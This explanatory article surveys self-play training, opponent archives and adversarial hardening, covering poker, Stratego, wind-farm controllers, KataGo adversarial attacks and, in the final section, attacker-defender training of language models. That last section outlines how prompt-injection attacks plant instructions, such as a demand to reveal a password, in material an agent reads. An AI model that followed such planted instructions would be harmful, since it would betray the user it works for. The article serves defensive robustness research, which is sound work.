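The second memory is an archive of behaviour rather than opponents. In Leduc hold'em it had room for 2 million actions, and the algorithm replaced entries so that every past action was equally likely to remain. After 20 million actions, for example, it would hold one in ten, from all stages of training. With this memory, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent actions, training diverged.

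This is unusually direct evidence that a long history can stabilise networks trained with gradient methods, although it comes from one small game. The history also has to affect play during training. When Heinrich and Silver trained a network to imitate the average behaviour of DQN, a common reinforcement learning method, but did not use that network in play, the average did not approach an equilibrium.

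Like Nash memory, double oracle calculates an equilibrium mixture of the stored strategies. It then adds each player's exact best response to that mixture and repeats. In the worst case, it has to find every strategy in the game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the exact best response with a trained network:

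1. Each player starts with one stored policy (a rule for choosing actions), which acts at random.
2. The algorithm plays the stored policies against each other and records the average results in a table.
3. A solver uses the table to give each stored policy a probability.
4. Each player trains a new network by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other side with these probabilities.
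5. The algorithm freezes the new networks, adds them to the collections and returns to step 2.

The choice of probabilities in step 3 turns PSRO into several older methods.

| Opponents in training | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| Only the network still in training | Plain self-play |
| Only the latest frozen policy | Iterated best response |
| All frozen policies equally | Fictitious play |
| Equilibrium mixture of frozen policies | Double oracle |

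With equilibrium probabilities, PSRO is nearly the same as Parallel Nash Memory with reinforcement learning as its search method. The main difference is that Nash memory tests new strategies before admitting them, while basic PSRO adds every network it trains. Both methods produce a mixture that is safe only against strategies that training has already found. Lanctot and colleagues present PSRO as a generalisation of double oracle, but they also cite coevolution research on cycles and on overfitting to the current population.

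They also point out that a new network trained against opponents drawn with equilibrium probabilities gets no practice in situations the equilibrium strategies never reach, so it may play badly there. Their solvers therefore give every stored policy a minimum probability. With ten policies and a total of 10% set aside, each gets at least 1%.

Like Parallel Nash Memory, PSRO requires a lot of computation, because it keeps training new networks and adding to its table of results. With 50 policies per side and 1,000 games per pair, filling the table takes 2.5 million games. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the method's main computational bottleneck.

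### Why gradient learners spiral

Plain self-play needs none of this, but its learners can spiral away from an equilibrium, as in the disc game from the paper by Balduzzi and colleagues. An even simpler game illustrates how to prevent the spiraling. One player chooses a number *x* and the other a number *y*. The first player's score is *xy* and the second's is −*xy*. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0.

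The first player's gradient is *y* and the second's is −*x*. If both take a step of 0.1 at the same time, *x* becomes *x* + 0.1*y* and *y* becomes *y* − 0.1*x*. The squared distance from the equilibrium, *x*² + *y*², grows by exactly 1% with each step, so the distance grows by a factor of √1.01. After 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far from it as when they started.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. After 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the players are 1.65 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started. But the average of all the points they visited is within 3% of that starting distance from the equilibrium, because positions on opposite sides of the equilibrium nearly cancel out.

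This is the difference between average-iterate convergence, where the average of all versions approaches an equilibrium, and last-iterate convergence, where the latest version does. Fictitious play and CFR guarantee only the first. Double oracle's guarantee also applies to a mixture, not to its latest best response. Averaging networks' weights doesn't generally average their behaviour, so one has to keep the old networks, as PSRO does, or train another network to imitate their average behaviour, as NFSP does.

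The alternative is to change the learning rule so that the latest version converges. Suppose we add a pull towards zero, with a strength of 1, to each player's update. The first player's update becomes *x* + 0.1(*y* − *x*), and the second's becomes *y* + 0.1(−*x* − *y*). The distance now shrinks by a factor of √0.82, or about 0.906, at each step. After 100 steps it is about 0.00005 of its initial value, without any stored opponents.

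### Choosing where to pull

The pull worked so well here because it pointed to the equilibrium, which a learner normally doesn't know. If it points to *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 instead, the players settle at (0.5, −0.5), a compromise between the target and the equilibrium. Reducing the pull's strength to 0.1 brings them to within about 0.1 of the equilibrium.

A weaker pull also needs smaller steps. With a strength of 0.01 and steps of 0.1, the players spiral outwards again. With steps of 0.01, they converge, but very slowly. A practical compromise is to start with a strong pull and large steps, then reduce both.

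The simplest commonly used pull on the policy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more evenly over the available actions. This pulls it towards choosing uniformly at random, which is the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors but not in most games.

Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, pulls towards a chosen policy called the magnet. Each update maximises

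expected value − *α* × (distance from the magnet) − (1/*η*) × (distance from the current policy)

Here *α* is the strength of the pull, *η* is the step size, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures both distances. For example, with a uniform magnet and *α* × *η* = 0.1, one update changes a player's probabilities of choosing two equally good actions from 90% and 10% to about 88% and 12%.

In some settings, the method provably converges exponentially fast if the pull is fixed and the steps are small enough, but it converges to a compromise called a quantal response equilibrium. With a uniform magnet, the player chooses each action at a single decision with probability proportional to exp(value/*α*). If one of two actions is worth half a point more, the player still chooses the worse one 27% of the time with *α* = 0.5, but only 0.7% with *α* = 0.1. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that exploitability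 therefore stays above zero, and that its developers know of no convergence proof for versions that weaken the pull or change the magnet during training.

*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves a related result for a policy gradient method in games with hidden information and several moves. The method is guaranteed to come close to a regularised equilibrium at some point in training, though not necessarily at the end.

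### DeepNash's moving reference

DeepNash is a DeepMind program that plays Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their 40 pieces. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with regularised Nash dynamics, which repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards so that a player pays a penalty for choosing an action more often than a reference policy does, and the opponent receives that penalty as a bonus.
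2. Train in this modified game until the policies settle.
3. Make the settled policies the new reference and start again.

The paper illustrates this with matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, one wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. At equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. Starting from a reference that plays heads 99.9% of the time, the first round settles at 90% heads for one player and 26% for the other. Using each round's result as the next reference gives about 47% and 39% after the second round, and 48% and 50% after the third. Because the reference moves closer to the equilibrium, the pull toward the reference can stay strong without holding the players far from equilibrium.

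The reference is a frozen copy of an earlier policy that limits how the learner changes. Unlike the policies in an archive, it is never used as an opponent. Perolat and colleagues call training against past versions a helpful trick that lacks theoretical foundations and is hard to tune. They did not test a version of DeepNash that used an archive.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon site in April 2022, which put it third in the site's rankings. Stratego is far too large for anyone to calculate DeepNash's exploitability, so these results show how well it played against those opponents, not how close it came to an equilibrium.

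### Seven algorithms on five games

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy gradients had a bad reputation in hidden-information games because researchers had used them with the wrong settings. Magnetic mirror descent raises expected reward, spreads out the policy and limits the size of each update, and PPO can do all three as well.

The researchers compared three ordinary policy gradient methods (PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet) with NFSP, PSRO, DeepNash's algorithm, and ESCHER, which is based on CFR. The games were Liar's Dice, which involves bluffing, and forms of noughts and crosses and 3-by-3 Hex in which players couldn't see each other's moves. In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Noughts and crosses and Hex each had two versions. If a player tries to use an occupied cell, the classical version lets them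 choose again, while the "abrupt" version ends their turn.

For each combination of game and algorithm, the researchers tried 50 settings with three runs each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the best five settings for each combination ten more times each with new random seeds, which added 1,750 runs. These reruns matter because the best of 50 settings may have ranked first partly by luck. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

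The three ordinary policy gradient methods did about equally well. NFSP and DeepNash's algorithm sometimes matched them but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in most cases, and ESCHER did poorly throughout. Direct matches between the trained players gave similar results.

PSRO's results were so poor that Rudolph and colleagues also tried training each new network for longer. The table shows the exploitability that the best tenth of settings achieved or beat, where 1 is the worst possible.

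| Game | 125–8,000 games per network | 2,500–160,000 games per network |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, classical | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Hex, abrupt | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Noughts and crosses, classical | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Noughts and crosses, abrupt | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Training each network for longer made the results worse, probably because it left time for fewer networks. If a game takes about ten steps, training one network for 160,000 games takes 1.6 million steps, so the budget allows only about six networks. A mixture of so few policies can easily remain exploitable.

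PSRO found an equilibrium in some runs of classical Hex. But in that game the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, whatever the second player does. A single good network is therefore enough, so these runs provide little evidence about whether PSRO can build a mixture.

### How far the result goes

The winning methods were ordinary, but they did best on average with entropy bonuses of 0.05 to 0.2, well above the defaults of 0 to 0.01 in seven popular software libraries. Rudolph and colleagues warn that naive self-play can fail completely in these games. Their result supports self-play with a large entropy bonus, not self-play without any protection against cycling.

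The methods also differ in more than their use of an archive. PSRO and NFSP trained their best responses with DQN, which learns the value of each action and normally picks the highest-valued one. The three ordinary methods directly adjust the probability of each action, so a single network can learn to randomize between actions. They also used one network for both players, whereas PSRO and NFSP trained separate ones. Testing PSRO with PPO as its learner, or PPO with the same entropy bonus and a pool of snapshots, would better isolate the archive's effect.

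Tuning may also have favoured the ordinary methods. The search for their entropy bonus started from 0.05, a value that had already worked for magnetic mirror descent, and ranged from an eighth to eight times that value. Many of NFSP's starting values came from an example for Leduc hold'em, a far smaller game. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the other methods may lie outside their search, and that longer runs might change the ranking. They tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist.

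These are good reasons not to conclude that archives are useless. But the study undermines a common argument for them, that gradient learners need stored opponents to handle hidden information.

Even the best methods remained some way from equilibrium. In a check of their software, Rudolph and colleagues measured an approximate exploitability of 0.14 for magnetic mirror descent in classical noughts and crosses and 0.20 in abrupt Hex. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) identified one source of error. PPO normally judges an action partly by what the player happens to do next, which adds noise when good play is random. Averaging over all possible next actions lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned policy gradient methods. These tests did not include a comparison with an archive-based method.

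*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a new rule for weighting stored policies in PSRO, which was among the best of those tested after 100 rounds. The tests used exact best responses, so the results don't depend on how well each policy was trained. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports lower exploitability than earlier PSRO variants on games such as Leduc hold'em. Neither result shows that PSRO would beat well-tuned policy gradients on the larger games.

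### A snapshot pool against a pull

*FootsiesGym* provides a closer comparison, using a fighting game. It trained some agents with PPO and an entropy bonus, and others with the snapshot pool described earlier. All the agents had the same network structure and trained for 25 million steps, with five runs per method.

In direct matches, agents trained with the pool beat those from every other method on average. The developers also estimated each agent's exploitability by training new opponents against it three times. The pool and the PPO versions did not differ significantly on this measure. The developers had tuned the methods only roughly, and estimates from trained opponents are again only lower bounds on exploitability.

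They also tested EMAgnet, which pulls the network towards a moving average of its own past weights. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) developed it in *EMAgnet* because an entropy bonus pulls equally towards good and bad actions. When a game has many useless actions, a strong bonus makes the player keep trying them, while a weak one may no longer prevent cycling. Actions that the player has abandoned gradually fade from a moving average, but if the player is cycling, the average still reflects several recent strategies.

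Maidment and colleagues tested this on rock-paper-scissors and two card games. They also made versions in which players chose an action by moving across a grid, and forfeited if they ended up in the wrong place. In most of the games, EMAgnet was less exploitable than PPO with a gradually weakening entropy bonus, and its advantage was clearest when most sequences of moves led to a forfeit. In the grid version of rock-paper-scissors, it converged within 2 million steps, while one of the entropy methods learned almost nothing for the first 7 million.

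In the fighting game, however, EMAgnet was the easiest to exploit, and the difference from the snapshot pool was statistically significant. It still beat both PPO versions in direct matches. Averaging an agent's past weights may therefore not replace playing against its past versions, at least with rough tuning.

### Large games without a pool

In larger games, researchers again have to rely on matches. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that learned by playing against itself. The pull and the step sizes both decreased during training, and the program did not average past policies to stabilise learning. When the researchers weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

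Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The match was also a reasonable test of whether a human could exploit the program, because Niemeijer played the 20 games over three weeks, knew that it would not adapt to him, and received money for each win or draw. Training cost a few thousand dollars and used about 1/500 as much computation as DeepNash's training. Ataraxos also searches ahead during play, which DeepNash doesn't, so the result can't be credited to self-play alone.

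Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether training for a large strategy game requires a pool of opponents. In Generals.io, two players build armies and try to capture each other's base, seeing only the area around their territory. The program always trained against the current version of itself, with an entropy bonus and no human data. It became superhuman after seven days on four GPUs and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

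It did keep a kind of memory, because the version that played against humans was a moving average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 training iterations. Straka and colleagues suggest that this preserves behaviour against opponents the latest network no longer meets. From iteration 4,000 on, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one by a mean of 65 Elo points, although the gap later shrank to 32. The averaged network was never used as a training opponent, so it improved the finished player without stabilising training.

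This shows that a pool isn't necessary for superhuman play in such a game. The reported ablations don't include a pool, so they don't show whether one would have helped.

### Rare skills and other kinds of game

Small benchmark games may also make self-play look easier than it is. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) argues that games like those of Rudolph and colleagues require little or no exploration to find rewards. In the fighting game, one special attack requires the player to hold the attack button for 15 steps and then release it while moving. A player choosing actions at random does this about 0.001% of the time. One version of PPO learned the attack briefly, then lost it. A stronger entropy bonus could make such a skill harder to learn because it discourages long runs of the same action. An archive could preserve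 a snapshot that has the skill, but only if training finds the skill first.

The theory behind both approaches is also strongest for two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average score whatever the opponent does. In other games, its score can depend on the other players following the same equilibrium, and there may be several equilibria to choose from. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that PSRO's usual guarantees don't hold in these games. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) therefore replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated one, in which a shared signal recommends a policy to each player and no player gains by ignoring it.

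The regularised self-play methods behind Ataraxos also set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and in dou dizhu, where two players team up against a third. But Hanabi players share a single score and have no reason to exploit each other, so success in Hanabi is weak evidence about cycling between adversaries.

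## Go and wind-farm control: defenders trained against successive attackers

When a game is too large for researchers to calculate exploitability exactly, they can train an attacker against the finished player and count how often the attacker wins. They can then train the player to beat that attacker, train a new attacker against the improved player, and repeat. Researchers have done this over many rounds with a wind-farm controller and a superhuman Go program, both neural networks trained with gradient-based methods. Each round adds an attacker to the archive. If players that resist all the old attackers also tend to resist the next one, the archive is a good test of robustness as well as a training aid.

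### A controller with false readings

The air behind a wind turbine is slower, so a second turbine in this wake produces less power. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind reduces its output but pushes the wake aside, which can raise the total power. A central controller that does this depends on sensors, which may be faulty or hacked. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers against an adversary that falsifies the sensor readings.

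The simulated farm had two turbines in a line, with a light wind from almost due west. Every ten seconds, the controller could change the angle of each turbine. Its reward was the farm's gain in power over a baseline in which both turbines face straight into the wind, and the adversary's reward was the negative of this. The adversary received the true readings and could add errors to them of up to 4 metres per second for wind speed, 10 degrees for wind direction, 20 degrees for a turbine's angle and half a megawatt for its power. It could change each error by only a tenth of the limit at a time, so an error took 100 seconds to reach the limit. The controller and the adversary were both small networks trained with PPO.

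Quick and colleagues compared three training schemes. In the "arms race", each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. In the archive scheme, which they call synthetic self-play, the controller faced a randomly chosen opponent in each episode, either an earlier adversary or ordinary random sensor noise. In the third, one controller and one adversary trained simultaneously.

The researchers then picked the best controller and the strongest adversary from each scheme, added a controller trained only on random noise, and tested every controller against every adversary. The arms-race controller was by far the most robust, producing 7.9% more power than the baseline even in its worst case. The controller trained on random noise lost 39% in its worst case. Quick and colleagues also mention a worst-case loss of 32% but don't say in the text which of the other schemes it belongs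 to.

The archive did better when there was no adversary. With accurate sensors, its controllers were the best of the three schemes in nearly all iterations. The arms-race controllers were less steady. They did worst at iteration 4 and recovered after iteration 6, but the controller from iteration 9 had again forgotten how to use accurate readings. The archive didn't entirely prevent this forgetting, since its controllers also got worse with accurate sensors after iteration 8, while the simultaneously trained controller did not.

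### Why the archive may have lost

The archive of opponents doesn't include accurate sensors, so the network was not training with them during the decline after iteration 8. Random noise was the closest substitute, and its share of the training episodes shrank as adversaries accumulated, to about one in ten by iteration 9. This may explain the decline, and giving accurate sensors a fixed share of the episodes would be an easy way to test it.

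Splitting training time among opponents may also explain why training against the archive gave a worse worst-case result. Each iteration lasted 250,000 time steps. In the arms race, the defender faced the newest adversary for all of them, but with ten opponents in the archive, it faced the newest for only about 25,000. Quick and colleagues did not test a mixture with a fixed share for the newest adversary, like the half-and-half mixture that worked best for AlphaStar.

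The arms race discarded old adversaries during training, but Quick and colleagues used all of them to decide which controller to keep. For each scheme, they averaged every controller's results against all of that scheme's adversaries and chose the best, which for the arms race was controller 7. The controller from iteration 9 did poorly when its sensors worked.

A more basic reason to be cautious about the ranking is that Quick and colleagues appear to have trained each scheme only once, and they warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results. They also averaged each result over only five test episodes. The simultaneous scheme collected its data from one simulation at a time, while the other two used six in parallel, so it is fairer to compare the arms race with the archive than to compare either with simultaneous training.

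Simultaneous training seems to have ended with the adversary dominating the controller. Its adversaries looked by far the strongest against controllers from their own run, but the strongest adversary in the comparison across training schemes came from the arms race. The simultaneously trained adversaries may have scored highly in their own run only because its controllers were weak.

A hand-built controller calculates the turbines' angles with an internal simulation. False readings can reduce its output to the baseline but no lower, so it could not lose 39% as the noise-trained network did. In four of the tests against arms-race adversaries, however, it gained almost nothing. The protection also assumes that the turbines know the true average wind direction, so a hacker who could falsify that as well might do more damage.

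The 7.9% gain is a worst case only among the adversaries in this comparison. In the arms race, adversaries consistently dominated the controllers they had trained against, so an attacker trained specifically against controller 7 might do more harm than the ones that were strongest overall. The Go experiments tested for this by training new attackers against each finished defender.

### Beating a superhuman player without playing well

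In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could query KataGo's network to predict its moves but couldn't see its weights. They played against weak versions first, and moved on to stronger versions and ones using more search once they won often enough.

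The first attacker led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

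The researchers trained another attacker against the patched program, and it found a quite different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which it plays well above human level, and 72% at 10 million visits. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

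The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but the attacker plays so badly that amateurs beat it. According to the spinning-top hypothesis, there should be few such cycles among highly skilled players, but this one includes KataGo, which is far better than any human.

### Training on positions from old attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other versions of the attack. The archive here holds positions rather than opponents, and KataGo plays both sides from each one, so it can practise escaping the attack without anyone running the attacker.

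This training worked against the original attacker, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits of search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against hardened networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings of stones, in a slightly different way.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained two more attackers against a KataGo network from December 2023. One, a cyclic attacker, won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other won 91% at 512 visits with an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to take one back. A rule against repeating positions prevents the recapture, which lets the attacker rescue a group that KataGo had counted as dead.

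Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which builds a larger and longer ring. This attacker won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits, and 56% at 65,536.

Training the new attacker took 9% as much computation as training KataGo, including all the earlier training that the attacker built on. The last stage, which adapted an existing attacker to the May network, took 293 GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo. Someone who already had the older attacker could therefore break the new defence with less than 1% of the computation used to train the defender.

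### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer had to preserve its ordinary playing strength, so he used very few games with attacks in them. Tseng and colleagues were willing to sacrifice some strength, and hardened a KataGo network from June 2022 much more intensively:

1. The defender plays 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
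2. When its win rate stops rising, the researchers freeze the defender.
3. The attacker then trains against this frozen defender, starting from its own previous weights.
4. The improved attacker becomes the opponent in the next round.

As in the wind farm's arms race, the defender never played the older attackers again. But it kept training on games from the earlier rounds, because KataGo learns from a store of recent games that was large enough to hold them all. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this, though they think it probably helped the defenders resist old attackers.

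The experiment therefore used an archive of games, somewhat like the memory of past actions in neural fictitious self-play. Stored games need no further computation to produce, but they contain only the mistakes that earlier defenders made. If the defender develops a new weakness to an old attacker, a live copy of that attacker might exploit it and generate a useful training example.

Each defender soon won over 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it trained on. With at least 16 visits, it also generally beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. The defenders remained vulnerable when they used almost no search.

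The attackers had no such history. They trained for longer and had a smaller store of games, so each round's data disappeared during the next. Yet they could still generally beat the defenders from all earlier rounds, which makes it hard to credit the defenders' stored games with preventing forgetting. A run in which the defenders' store held only the current round would show whether the older games matter.

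The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 rarely won when the defender had 16 or more visits, but the attacker from round 9 beat all of those defenders even at 4,096 visits. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck refining a mediocre version of the attack. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defender is safe, and it also gives the next defender little to learn from.

### The next attacker

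Tseng and colleagues tested the ninth defender against the attacker from round 9, which no defender had trained against. They also trained two attackers that had no access to any of the intermediate defenders. The "atari" attacker started from an early version of the original attacker that didn't yet use rings. It is named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. The "stalling" attacker started from the finished original and begins each game by passing several times.

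The table compares attackers that had already contributed to a defender's training with newly trained ones. The numbers in brackets are the defender's visits per move.

| Defender | Attackers used in its training | Newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original cyclic: 0 of 50 games (32) | Cyclic: 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic: 3% (4,096); gift: 0% (512) | Larger cyclic: 75% (4,096) |
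| Ninth defender | Round 8: about 3% (300) | Round 9: 59% (4,096); atari: 81% (512); stalling: 91% (512) |

A defender's resistance to old attackers was thus a poor predictor of its resistance to new ones. In each case, the defender lost few or no games to the attackers it had faced in training, but many to new attackers trained to beat it. The round 9 attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

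The training did make some attacks harder. The atari and stalling attackers each won only about 5% of games against defenders using 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against the unhardened network. But Tseng and colleagues don't take this as proof that only the round 9 attacker could beat a defender using that much search, because the original attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked.

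Hardening also made the ninth defender somewhat weaker overall. With equal search, it lost 66% of games to the network it started from, although it remained far stronger than any human.

### Gaps rather than forgetting

The attackers and defenders both made historical progress. If they had been cycling as in rock-paper-scissors, the latest attacker would have lost to some earlier defender. The defenders struggled because new attacks differed from all the stored ones.

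The attackers from all nine rounds captured rings, and differed mainly in where the ring lay, how big it was and what was inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who knew how to stop one could almost certainly stop them all. KataGo's networks seem to have learned separate defenses against different versions of the attack.

Suppose the attack has 100 versions that look different to the network, and each round protects the defender against the version it meets and four similar ones. After nine rounds, the defender beats all nine old attackers every time but is still vulnerable to 55 versions, and a new attacker needs to find only one of them. The defender would have a perfect score against the archive after every round, whether 95 versions still worked or none did.

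The stored games were probably less varied because each attacker continued training from its predecessor, whereas AlphaStar's main exploiters restarted. Restarting takes more compute, and over nine rounds Tseng and colleagues already used 5,114 GPU-days on attackers, compared with 282 on defenders. They suggest looking for attack methods that need less compute, which would allow training against many more attackers.

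KataGo's networks recognise patterns by combining information from neighbouring points, so they might have trouble seeing a large ring as a whole. Tseng and colleagues therefore also trained a different type of network, a vision transformer, from scratch by self-play. It reached the level of top human professionals, but a cyclic attacker trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of fading as the network became stronger. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly to blame, because a network that only plays its equal may never lose games by misjudging rings. Both Go papers list possible remedies that use a population of opponents, including policy-space response oracles, but neither tests them on Go.

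### Attackers trained on someone else

Quick and colleagues estimated global progress with attackers from other runs. This method can miss weaknesses that an attacker would find if it trained against the defender being tested. For example, Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions that the gift attacker exploited in the December 2023 network. The attacker appeared to be highly specialised to that network and couldn't reliably steer the older ones into those positions, so testing them against it could miss the weakness.

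The wind-farm and Go results therefore don't conflict. The arms-race controller did well against the strongest adversaries from three training schemes, while the hardened Go networks lost to attackers trained specifically against them. To learn whether the arms-race controller is really more robust than the archive-trained one, Quick and colleagues would have to freeze each controller and train several new adversaries against it from different starting points.

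A later experiment outside games followed the same pattern as the Go experiments for one round. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a neural network that helps correct errors in quantum computers, and an attacker trained to make it fail. Training the network on attacks cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, while the network's accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. Successful attacks on the input that the attacker had exploited most fell by 96%. A retrained attacker then found a different weak input, which accounted for most of its successes.

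No later attempt to harden KataGo appears to have withstood newly trained attackers. Go should be one of the easier domains to defend, because the defender is already superhuman and the attacker can only make legal moves, whereas someone attacking a language model can write anything.

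## Language models: attackers and defenders trained together

Developers also train language models to resist attacks by pairing them with an opponent that learns. An attacker model writes text meant to make a defender model misbehave, and reinforcement learning updates both. Both usually start as models already trained on a large amount of human writing, and the defender has to remain useful as well as safe. Two of the studies below compared this training with and without an archive of past opponents, and both found that the archive helped a little.

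### How the game works

In a jailbreak, the attacker plays a user who wants help with something harmful, and the defender can simply refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the defender reads while working for somebody else, such as a web page or an email. Refusing is then the wrong response, because the defender should ignore the planted instructions and finish its task. A round of training against prompt injection runs roughly as follows:

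1. The algorithm picks a task for the defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to reveal a password.
2. The attacker writes a piece of text, which the algorithm inserts into material that the defender will read.
3. The defender works on the task, often over several steps and with tools such as a web browser.
4. A program or another language model checks whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender finished the task.
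5. Reinforcement learning makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely.

Many of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model attempt each task several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a defender scores 1 in six of eight attempts and 0 in the other two, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each good attempt gets a value of +0.58 and each bad one gets −1.73. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every value is zero and the defender learns nothing from them.

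A defender rewarded only for safety could learn to refuse everything. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the defender 1 point for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without finishing, and −1 if the attack succeeds. If the defender resists an attack with probability *p* and always finishes the task when it does, it averages *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points. This is better than the −0.2 for giving up whenever *p* is above 0.4, so the rewards can favour attempting a task even when the attack is slightly more likely than not to succeed.

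Most of these methods, like AlphaStar's training, also penalise a model for drifting from its starting version. This penalty may reduce forgetting, which would leave less for an archive to prevent.

### GPT-Red's dips and its cross-play matrix

In July 2026 OpenAI described the largest published training run of this kind. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with roughly as much computation as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. The attacker can change only one tool response or a limited set of files, but it can test draft attacks on the defender before submitting one.

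In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues tracked an attacker's success rate against a defender trained at the same time. The rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist the attacker's current approach, and recovered when the attacker found another. They consider this a sign of healthy training. But the rate is relative to the current defender, so the curve could look the same if the attacker kept returning to approaches it had used before.

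Two other observations make simple cycling unlikely. More complex kinds of attack appeared only later in training, and in a cross-play matrix, later attackers were almost monotonically better against every saved version of the defender. The attacker apparently kept its old skills, although the description of the algorithm includes no training against stored checkpoints.

The matrix provides less evidence about the defender's memory. The early attackers were weak against all the defenders, so a later defender's resistance to them may not depend on memory.

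Wallace and colleagues also trained defenders against frozen attackers, some of which could test their drafts on the defender. Defenders that faced a learning attacker improved fastest and were the most robust on tests they had not trained on. When only the attacker learned, it became good at beating its own target but did worse against others. These comparisons show that training against a changing opponent helps. None of the reported experiments removes past opponents from training, so they don't show what an archive contributes.

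### Old opponents and varied opponents

In preliminary runs with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In one experiment, the attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, and attacks it designed for one did not always work on the other eight.

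For the final run, they used a set of past production models, up to and including GPT-5.5. These opponents were both old and varied, because each came from a different training run. Old opponents guard against forgetting, and varied ones, like AlphaStar's exploiters, can expose new weaknesses. A pool can have one property without the other, since old snapshots from a single run may be much alike, and nine models released on the same day could still be varied.

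Wallace and colleagues say they use many defenders because this produces varied attacks. To test whether the defenders' age also mattered, they would have to replace the past production models with equally varied new ones. They also say that the defenders train alongside the attacker, but they don't specify whether the past models were frozen in the final run, which they would need to be to count as an archive.

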